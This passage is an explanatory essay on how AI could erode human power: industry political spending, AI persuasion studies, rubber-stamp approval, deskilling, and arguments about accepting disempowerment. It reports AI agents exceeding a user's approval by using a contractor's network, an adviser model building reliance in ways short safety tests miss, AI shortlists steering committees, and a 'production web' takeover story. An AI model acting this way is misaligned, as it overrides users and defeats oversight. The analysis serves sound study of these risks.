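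Election spending might still influence politicians it neither supports nor opposes. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and nobody can count the bills that legislators never introduce. But two other architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's support. Brockman also dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected. The employees had implicit influence because OpenAI still needs them.

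AI wealth can also support stricter rules. Anthropic gave about $40 million to Public First, and if that spending worked, it helped people who want more regulation. But Anthropic has a stake in the rules these candidates write, because it will have to follow them, and it gave far more than almost any other citizen or company could. Whichever network wins, a few people with AI wealth have had an unusually large say in the result.

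### State laws and the companies' positions

California and New York have both passed AI safety laws despite opposition from parts of the industry. How much these laws show about the industry's political influence depends on which parts objected, and to which version.

In 2024, Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and made them legally liable if they failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic cautiously supported it after amendments that the company had requested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead.

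New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed required companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. It also required them to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Leading the Future claimed in advertisements that the law would "crush innovation". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic voiced support for the signed version, even though OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

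These laws show that the industry cannot block all regulation. They are weaker evidence that legislatures can impose rules the leading developers strongly oppose, because both states adopted rules those developers could accept. The companies' lobbying may have led to the milder rules, or the governors may have thought milder rules were better policy.

### Who writes the rules

Companies can also gain influence because they understand AI better than the officials who regulate it. A government that cannot judge a technical rule itself has to rely on outside advice, and most people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them.

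On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on AI safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch the following week. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting said that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

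The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees everything and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no penalties or timeline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Nvidia signed, agreeing to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

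This is a clear case of *agenda control*, meaning power over which options reach the people who formally decide. Trump could have refused to sign the document, but an AI company's chief executive had started it. It is less clear that the companies changed the outcome, because Trump's administration already favoured light national rules and officials might have written something just as weak on their own. Settling this would take evidence such as a stricter government draft that was abandoned in favour of Zuckerberg's. The accord acknowledges that government regulation may be needed later, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026).

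The accord also doesn't prove that the government depended on the companies' expertise, because a civil servant could have written a page about audits and board committees. Expertise will matter more in deciding what an auditor should test and what counts as passing, which the accord leaves to the companies.

California's SB 813 would give private experts a more formal role. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill proposed that the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI systems. If a certified system later injured someone or damaged property, its developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. The state would gain access to skills that it might struggle to hire. However, if developers can choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis,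 when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The attorney general could withdraw a careless certifier's licence, but detecting the carelessness takes some of the same expertise. The bill shows how a state could come to rely on private judgment, but it isn't evidence that companies would succeed in swaying that judgment in their favour.

Governments also buy AI, and on Emerson's account, a supplier gains power over a government that cannot do without its systems. But companies want government contracts too. In PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), a lobbyist for OpenAI and others called the US government "a gigantic potential customer" and a "public validator" of new technology. Officials can switch suppliers as long as several companies offer similar systems. Switching becomes harder once an agency has built its records and procedures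 around one company's product and let go of the staff who used to do the work.

### Persuading people with AI

Companies and politicians could also use AI to change what voters want. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

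In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The researchers offered most of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and gave the debaters paid time to research the topics.

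| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

By the researchers' main estimate, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the average AI system. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

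The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, instead of 37. Groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

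A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for it. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. People who had talked about the charity four or five months earlier no longer donated measurably more when they received another £1.

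### What this means for elections

A campaign cannot pay every voter to read messages for 14 minutes. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and a campaign persuades 5% of them, or 15,000, to have such a conversation. Suppose also that each point of attitude change switches 1% of their votes, which is a generous assumption. Conversations on the day before the election would then change about 1,900 votes. Conversations ten months earlier would change 285, or about 0.1% of all votes cast. Either effect could decide a very close race, but neither would give the campaign anything like control over the election.

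The experiments don't show whether even this would happen. People often choose a candidate for reasons unrelated to any single policy, so changing their opinion of a policy may not change their vote. The participants also volunteered and heard from only one side, whereas in a real campaign people also hear responses from friends, news outlets and opponents. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last longer or whether people would tire of them.

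In experiments in the US, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI could persuade voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). But an experiment that changes what some voters say about a candidate cannot show what happens when every campaign uses the same method. In Anthropic's market experiment, the stronger model's advantages as buyer and seller nearly cancelled out when both sides had it. If AI persuasion works the same way, it would mostly help campaigns whose opponents have worse AI or cannot reach as many people.

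Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would still leave the companies that build AI with influence, because they can decide which positions their systems will argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities and local activists compete with wealthier opponents. A tenants' group, for example, might compete better with a property developer while both rely on an AI company that limits what its system will argue for them.

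AI companies could influence public opinion without running a campaign. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Newspaper owners have long been able to push their views, but they needed journalists and editors, some of whom objected or resigned. A small team at an AI company can change how its chatbot answers political questions, and millions of people will get the new answers in private conversations that no rival or critic sees. For now this is mostly a capability. It would become influence if companies used it to favour particular policies and people's views moved in response. If AI systems instead shaped opinion according to whatever their training happened to reward, without anyone choosing the slant, that would be a handover of power to AI.

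### From wealth to policy and back

Kulveit and colleagues worry most about these forms of influence working together. People might try to use their votes and shared values to protect their economic position. But companies that profit from replacing workers have both a reason and the money to influence the state and public opinion. If they succeed, they earn more and can spend more on further influence.

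A federal law that overrides state AI rules is a good policy on which to test this argument, because Leading the Future openly wants one. For the loop to work, each of these links has to hold:

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | AI makes companies and investors richer | Strong: Nvidia's value has grown about fivefold since the end of 2023 |
| Spending | They use some of the money for politics | Strong: lobbying and election records show it |
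| Elections | The money helps elect or win over lawmakers | Mixed: some primary victories, prominent defeats and at least one beneficiary who changed sides |
| Opinion | Companies make voters more favourable to the law | Conjecture: AI can persuade people in experiments, but nobody has shown this effect for this policy |
| Legislation | Congress overrides the state rules | Not yet: the industry has tried and failed |
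| Payoff | Companies earn more because of the law | Conjecture: it depends on what the state rules would have cost them |
| Reinvestment | They spend the extra profit on more influence | Conjecture: spending is growing, but without any payoff from this law |

Economic gains from AI have not turned into the federal legislation that some AI companies wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ban, so even the leading AI companies were not united behind it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave opponents of those laws some of what they wanted. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the court challenges may fail.

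Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can usually block federal regulation that AI companies dislike. But 41 senators can also block a federal law that would override state AI rules. The industry therefore needs much less influence to prevent national rules than to remove existing state rules.

Growing expenditure doesn't show that companies are gaining influence, since they may spend for even a small chance of a payoff. Suppose overriding state rules were worth $10 billion to AI companies and their investors. Spending $54 million would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than 0.54 percentage points ($54 million ÷ $10 billion). Nobody could detect an effect that small in election results or votes in Congress.

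The AI industry's wealth and political spending can also work against it. As both became more visible, candidates won votes by running against the industry. An adviser to former president Joe Biden told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than pro-AI money. If the adviser is right, each round of spending could make the next less effective.

The two loops could become stronger or weaker as AI improves. Today, the one that favours the industry can be checked by voters, state governments and employees such as those who objected to Brockman's donations. An AI company with few employees would have fewer people to object, and a state that drew most of its revenue from data centres would have more to lose by regulating them.

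## Who decides when people mostly approve what AI proposes?

Influence can shift from people to AI systems while the same people stay in charge, if the systems prepare the decisions and people only approve them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a woman whose phone offers to speed up her slow internet connection. She taps "Yes", and a swarm of AI agents gets to work. Twenty minutes later she learns that the connection could be 60% better, and declines to look at the technical details. Three months later, FBI agents come to her door because her home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. She approved the goal of a faster connection, but she never heard that the AI agents had chosen to use the contractor's network.

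Arbel and colleagues write that offloading decisions this way is the entire point of delegation. An assistant that asked about every step would save no time. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reports that some researchers fear people will become thoughtless "approvers". That depends on why people stop checking and what they can still do when they disagree.

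### Why competition discourages checking

Checking takes time and costs money, so a firm that does less of it can be faster and cheaper than its rivals. Suppose an AI system answers customers' requests for quotes. Each request brings in £100 of profit, and the system makes a serious mistake in 2% of its quotes. An employee could catch the mistakes, but checking costs £40 per quote and takes a day, and a quarter of the customers won't wait that long. The profit per request is then

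without checking: £100 − 2% × cost of a mistake

with checking: ¾ × £100 − £40 = £35

Checking saves the firm money only if the average mistake costs it more than £3,250. If all the customers were willing to wait, the threshold would be £2,000. The firm also counts only the costs it bears. If customers or strangers suffer half of the harm and cannot recover their losses, the average mistake has to do more than £6,500 of damage before checking is worthwhile for the firm.

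Better AI makes checking harder to justify. If the system's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the firm should check only if the average mistake costs it more than £13,000. People would then see fewer of the system's decisions, although each remaining mistake could do as much harm as before.

People will probably keep checking where a mistake would be much more expensive than the checks. An airline, for example, would lose much more from a crash than it spends on pilots. Laws can also require a human decision-maker, as in the US state of Delaware, where only people may serve as company directors. But requiring a person's signature is much easier than making sure they read what they sign.

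### Automated firms that trade with each other

Critch and Russell follow this competitive pressure to an extreme in *TASRA* (2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies. One of its stories describes a "production web" of automated companies. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells it, no company plans to become fully automated. Each automates one department at a time because that is more efficient. Automated companies then start to prefer each other as partners because they can make deals at machine speed, and eventually whole clusters of them trade only with one another.

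Human review can therefore make a firm lose business partners as well as customers. If an order passes through five firms and each approves it in a minute, the order takes five minutes. But the other four have to wait a day if one firm leaves the order for a manager to read the next morning. They would do better to find a faster partner, even if they have no objection to human managers.

In the story, several governments respond by requiring human oversight of major business decisions. Other countries then offer the companies tax incentives, because automated companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. Auditors learn little because the companies leave no records that people can follow. Even worried board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, people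 depend on them for basic needs. At best, shutting them down causes decades of economic hardship and perhaps famine. At worst, the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, and humanity dies out.

The early steps require only ordinary cost-cutting, and firms already take some of them. The later steps are much more speculative, because the companies have to keep expanding after they stop needing human customers, and their owners have to miss every chance to change the companies' goals while they still can. The story is more convincing when it describes how the right to close a company could lose its value, since an owner who can't understand what her company does has little basis for stepping in.

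Financial markets are the closest real example. For years, trading programs have dealt largely with one another, far faster than anyone can follow. In May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. No person could have stepped in quickly enough, but an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to end the fall. People kept some control through a rule they had written in advance. The exchange could write that rule because it knew what a crash would look like, but people might not have that knowledge about a slow drift in what companies produce.

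### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, a US research organisation, try to measure how much say people keep when groups bring AI into their decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Their model is based on *decisive coalitions*, which are sets of decision-makers who can settle an outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member to settle the outcome.

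The model includes three ways in which AI can reduce people's say:

- An organisation automates decisions, so fewer people take part in them.
- AI systems become members of the group that decides.
- AI systems gain agenda control by shaping which options reach the people who decide.

To track these changes, Moon and Boudreaux look at how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. For example, if a town planning committee of five decides by majority, any three members who agree can settle a vote. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows what happens if AI systems take over seats.

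| Seats held by AI systems | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Giving up just one seat in five removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. Once AI systems have two seats, people still hold a majority, but they can pass something without AI support only if all three of them agree. Giving up a third seat removes the last all-human coalition, so the two remaining people cannot pass anything by themselves, and the AI members can outvote them whenever all three agree. The people still have some influence, because they can win whenever one AI member sides with them.

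Now suppose the town abolishes two of the committee's five seats because software does part of the work. Only people vote, as before, but two of them have lost their vote, and any two of the remaining three members can settle a decision that used to take three. If the town abolishes four seats, one person decides everything.

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A committee with one member is in this state, but a committee of five that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, and each member has a veto. The number of minimal coalitions therefore means little without their size and membership.

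Few organisations give AI systems a formal vote. But if two members of the planning committee always vote as their AI assistants advise, the committee works much as if AI systems held two of its seats, although its minutes would still list five people.

Counting coalitions also cannot show who controls the AI members. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that a few companies and models will probably dominate the market for AI agents at first, so a few models could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. It argues this could either concentrate power in small groups or move it away from humans entirely. Suppose the committee's three AI members all run on one company's model and usually vote alike. If the company chooses how they vote, it has gained power over the town, but if nobody does, the AI systems have gained it.

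### Choosing the options instead of voting

Agenda control can decide an outcome even when people hold all five seats. Suppose the committee has to choose between flats, a library and a park for an empty site, and its members rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Flats | Library | Park |
| Two | Library | Park | Flats |
| One | Park | Flats | Library |

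An AI system studies the site and gives the committee a shortlist of two. The members then vote for whichever of the two they prefer:

- If the shortlist is flats and the library, flats win by 3 votes to 2.
- If it is the library and the park, the library wins by 4 votes to 1.
- If it is the park and flats, the park wins by 3 votes to 2.

The AI system can produce any of the three results by choosing what to leave out. All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans, every member votes freely, and a majority supports whatever wins.

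This example is unusual because the majority's preferences run in a circle. More often, one option would beat each of the others. The AI system then couldn't make just any option win, but it could still keep the most popular one from winning by leaving it off the shortlist.

Members can ask for an option to go back on the list if they know it exists. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people may never learn what the AI system excluded. He thinks AI could eventually shape all the options people see, and that this might feel like a relief because deciding would have become so easy.

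Human officials who prepare options for committees have always had this kind of power, and so did Zuckerberg when he drafted the White House accord. But officials differ in their views and make different mistakes. If thousands of committees used the same AI model, they could all miss the same kind of option, and comparing the options they were given would not reveal the omission.

### When people have too much to check

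Software companies keep unusually good records of who approves what. Traditionally, a colleague reads a programmer's change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied 802 developers at a company that ordered them to double their output with AI. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%.

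If the number of changes doubled, as the company wanted, people would have reviewed 89 of every 100 changes before the order and 136 of the 200 that replaced them. That is about 50% more reviewing, but the number of changes that no person had read would have grown almost sixfold, from 11 to 64. The study found that people did not review any faster and that the company kept up by routing work around human review.

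Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI's work automatically when they did look at it. After the order, changes written by AI received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 22% longer from start to finish. AI's changes were also about 56% larger, but the company accepted them at the same rate as others. The equal acceptance rate could mean that the code was equally good or that reviewers missed more in the larger changes.

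The study covers only one company, and the changes that skipped human review may have been the least important. Automated reviewers also catch some faults that tired people miss. The figures show that people checked a smaller share of the work, but not that the software got worse or that the company's managers lost control of it.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) looks at how developers experience this pressure. Rising volume can tire reviewers and lead them to skim or skip changes. Some developers use AI to help them understand a change or decide which parts to focus on. The second use gives the AI system a form of agenda control, since a reviewer is unlikely to find a fault in code she skipped on its advice. Companies also disagree about whether people should review code at all. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its AI agents that people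 must not review the code, while some developers online insist that humans "own the merge button", the one that accepts a change. A reviewer who controls that button still has little influence if she has no time to read the changes she accepts.

AI companies are delegating some of their own research too. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also relied on its own models to judge who was leading, so the exact share is uncertain, though rating error is unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise. People still supervise this work, but the figure doesn't show who chose the research goals or how often supervisors rejected what Claude proposed.

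### Handing over personal decisions

Some people let AI decide for them even outside work, where nobody orders them to use it faster. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

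Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, which Claude could create by confirming a delusion, for example. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgments or important personal decisions were rarer, though each of these two kinds occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

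Moderate or severe cases were much more common on personal subjects, making up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. Some people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and sent its messages almost unchanged. A few later regretted it and said the messages did not sound like them.

Among the conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The exceptions were those in which people showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment, often with regret. An AI company that trained its models only on users' immediate approval might therefore produce models that encourage people to defer to them. But in a test with 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness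 did not give clearly higher or lower scores to responses that encouraged deference.

The risky conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The researchers don't know why, but the users who leave ratings may have changed, or people may have grown more comfortable discussing their problems with AI.

The study mainly measures the potential for harm, because researchers could not see what people really valued or what most of them did next. It also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. When people checked the larger model's ratings, over 95% were within one step of their own. That standard is generous on a four-step scale, since "mild" is within one step of every rating except "severe".

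*Who's in Charge?* doesn't count someone as disempowered if she follows good advice that fits her values, even if she could no longer manage without it. Its results therefore reveal little about this kind of dependence, which may be far more common than delusions.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models how such dependence could build up. It starts from the common view that an AI system that only gives advice is safe, because people can ignore it. Its example is a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, stops because they are usually right, and a year later could not find the way alone. In the model, a person's reliance is the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes with each round:

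new reliance = (1 − fading) × old reliance + growth × (1 − old reliance)

Suppose each round of AI advice turns 10% of a person's remaining independent behaviour into reliance, and 2% of her existing reliance fades. If she starts with no reliance, she follows the advice 60% of the time after ten rounds and eventually about 83% of the time, even though she is free to ignore it in every round.

How fast reliance grows depends partly on the adviser, since flattering or engaging messages can speed it up. By building reliance, an adviser can lose some approval now but gain more influence later, so doing this benefits the adviser only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, an adviser that maximises its total reward never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does so in sessions of sixteen. A safety test based on short conversations could miss this behaviour.

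The model assumes that reliance grows with use and doesn't test whether it does. It also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own. A driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route. People who use AI that way could become more capable with every round.

### What people forget how to do

Approving a proposal is a real decision only if the person can recognise a bad one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) tested whether doctors keep that ability after they start working with AI. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths in the bowel during an examination. They then did some examinations with the system and some without it. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI to those from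 the three months before the system was introduced.

Before, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the rate was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 of these examinations.

The study covered 1,443 patients, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Because the study compares two periods, something other than the system may have caused the drop. For example, the clinics did many more examinations in the second period, and busier doctors may find less. The study needs to be repeated with a comparison group of doctors who never used the system. Still, it measures doctors' skill with real patients, and three months would be a short time for that skill to decline.

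People can lose a skill without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The loss matters more when people need the skill to check the AI system or to do without it. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths is also worse at noticing when the system misses one.

Skill loss could spread beyond the people who use AI. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who learn things for themselves also add to the shared stock, as a programmer does by posting a fix she worked out. If AI gives accurate enough answers, people have less reason to make that effort, and the shared stock shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately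 accurate AI can make people better off in the model, while very accurate AI agents make them worse off. The model also has a tipping point, a level general knowledge has to stay above.

The working paper has not gone through peer review, and its result is theoretical. The result depends on people continuing to supply knowledge that AI cannot produce. If AI systems also made discoveries and explained them well, general knowledge could grow even while people learned less on their own. People would then depend on AI for that knowledge without being more ignorant.

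### Delegating without giving up control

People have always delegated, and it often makes them more powerful. A director who checked every invoice could not run a large company. Boudreaux told RAND that AI has in many ways increased his agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations he never expected to be able to make. He sets out his own ideas before asking AI anything, because he worries that he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him.

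AI can also help people question decisions they used to approve without checking. A town councillor who receives a 600-page budget the night before a vote cannot read it all, so she usually votes with her party. She could ask an AI what happened to the money for her area's buses, find the page and challenge that part of the budget in the meeting. Delegating the reading would give her more influence over the budget.

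Many people seem to want this kind of help. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked people what assistance they would like with community decisions. For spending local taxes, 47.8% chose AI and 28.0% chose humans. CIP distinguishes AI that replaces human decision-making from AI that people use to extend their own agency. The survey is evidence of demand for the second kind, but it doesn't show that people who start with AI assistance will keep making the decisions themselves.

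Sienicki and Sienicki argue that meaningful agency doesn't require people to supervise every action or understand every part of a system. A manager who delegates keeps her power if she can judge the work, refuse it and replace whoever does it. If she loses any of these abilities, she may still sign off on decisions but have little power over them.

A manager can judge an AI system's work by checking a small part of it. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions a week and 2% of them are bad. If she picks 50 at random each week and can recognise a bad one, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first week and more than a 99% chance within five weeks. This works only if she chooses the sample herself, because the AI system could leave out bad decisions. It also fails if she can no longer recognise a bad decision, a skill the Polish doctors may have begun to lose.

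To have a real say, people must be able to refuse a proposal without losing too much. The firm that sends out quotes can switch off its AI system at any time, but if its rivals answer in seconds, it will lose customers every day the system is off. If the law required every firm to check its quotes, one firm could refuse a bad proposal without losing business to the others. In the production web story, countries competing for automated companies undermine this kind of rule.

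Replacing an AI system requires a rival product or people who still know how to do the job. Two suppliers offer little choice if both build on the same model, and a company that has dismissed its experienced staff may need years to train replacements.

How often people approve what AI proposes doesn't show whether they still control the decisions. A manager may accept 99% of her team's proposals because the team knows what she would reject and never suggests it. Her power would be visible only if someone proposed something she disliked. Another manager may accept 99% because she has stopped reading them. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI, but both managers would have the same low override rate.

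A manager who can judge, refuse and replace her AI systems may still gain power over other people. For example, a minister who can overrule her AI systems at any time has lost no power to them, but if the systems replace 500 officials, she no longer has to worry that some of those officials might refuse an unlawful order.

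## Does losing relative power matter if people become richer?

A manager who no longer reads what her AI systems propose may still earn more every year. Matthew Barnett thinks humanity could likewise lose power and still get richer. In a 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could even be good.

### The case for accepting a smaller share

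Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses the decline of Europe's landed aristocrats as a warning. Barnett doesn't think this decline made them worse off as individuals, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense, and some of them invested in industry and did very well. Most people weren't aristocrats, and they gained. In Barnett's comparison, humans are the aristocrats and AI systems are everyone else. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, their gains count too. Trading with them could also make humans richer.

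His fuller argument, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, limits this claim to peaceful disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls but AI systems do not attack them, impoverish them or take away their legal rights.

In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett gave the example of people who receive less than 1% of world income and still live very well. If people's share fell from 100% to 1% while the economy grew 100-fold and the population stayed the same, their average income would not fall. Growth of that size would take about 28 years at 18% a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

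The history is less reassuring than Barnett suggests. In a discussion of Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others gave counterexamples, including the French royal family, the Qing dynasty and the landowners who lost their estates to land reform or communism. Noble families that kept their money are also easier to find today than those that lost it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that, as far as he understands, English aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms.

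The comparison also fits only one of the two ways people could lose power, a handover to AI systems. Aristocrats were a small minority, and their decline spread power more widely. If AI instead concentrates power in a few companies, nearly everyone loses relative power as the aristocrats did, and only a few people gain. Barnett's argument gives no reason to accept that outcome. Even in a handover, AI systems might not prosper as workers did. A commenter on *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* notes that other people caught up with the aristocrats by earning wages, whereas AI systems would probably earn only what it costs to run them.

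### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Economic growth can give everyone more clothes and better phones, but it can't create more land in the centre of a city. Suppose a woman earns 100 and spends 20 of it on land. Her income then doubles, but the price of land triples because richer people and companies bid for it. If she still spends a fifth of her income on land, she can afford

new amount of land = growth of her income ÷ growth of the price = 2 ÷ 3 = 67%

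of what she had before, or a third less.

If everyone spends a fifth of their income on land and the amount of land is fixed, the price of land triples when total income triples. Someone whose income only doubles can then buy a third less land than before, because her share of total income has fallen by a third. When the supply of something is fixed, how much of it she gets depends on her income compared with other people's, however rich she becomes.

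But she isn't poorer overall, because she could keep all her land for 60 and still have 140 left for everything else, compared with 80 before. If she already owns the land, the price rise makes her richer. Cities can also build upwards, so homes are less limited than land.

Political influence is more strictly limited than land, because nobody can gain more say over a decision without someone else having less. The law gives each adult one vote and bans selling it, but it doesn't protect access to politicians in the same way. A senator with one free hour must still choose between meeting a tenants' group and meeting a technology company's lobbyists, even if economic growth has made both richer.

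### Bidding against data centres

Electricity is a real test, because data centres now compete with households for it. This doesn't always raise prices. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a million megawatt-hours (MWh), so it has to charge $100 per MWh to cover them. If a data centre buys another 250,000 MWh and the grid has capacity to spare, that charge falls to $80. If the grid has to spend an extra $50 million a year on new lines and power plants to serve the data centre, the charge rises to $120.

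Researchers have found both effects. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill?* (2026), which covers 2015 to 2024, found that household electricity prices fell by 3.5% when data centre capacity doubled. EPRI gets much of its funding from electricity companies.

Newer estimates mostly find small increases. Data centres built between 2020 and 2025 raised household electricity prices by $1.70 per MWh and industrial prices by $5.40, according to a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania paper described in Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026). That explains about 4% of the total rise in household prices and 15% of the rise in industrial prices. A typical American household uses 10 or 11 MWh a year, so it would pay about $18 more a year. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026)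 reports an effect about twice as large. For household bills in New Jersey, Tuvel (2026) answered "mostly not yet" in *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*.

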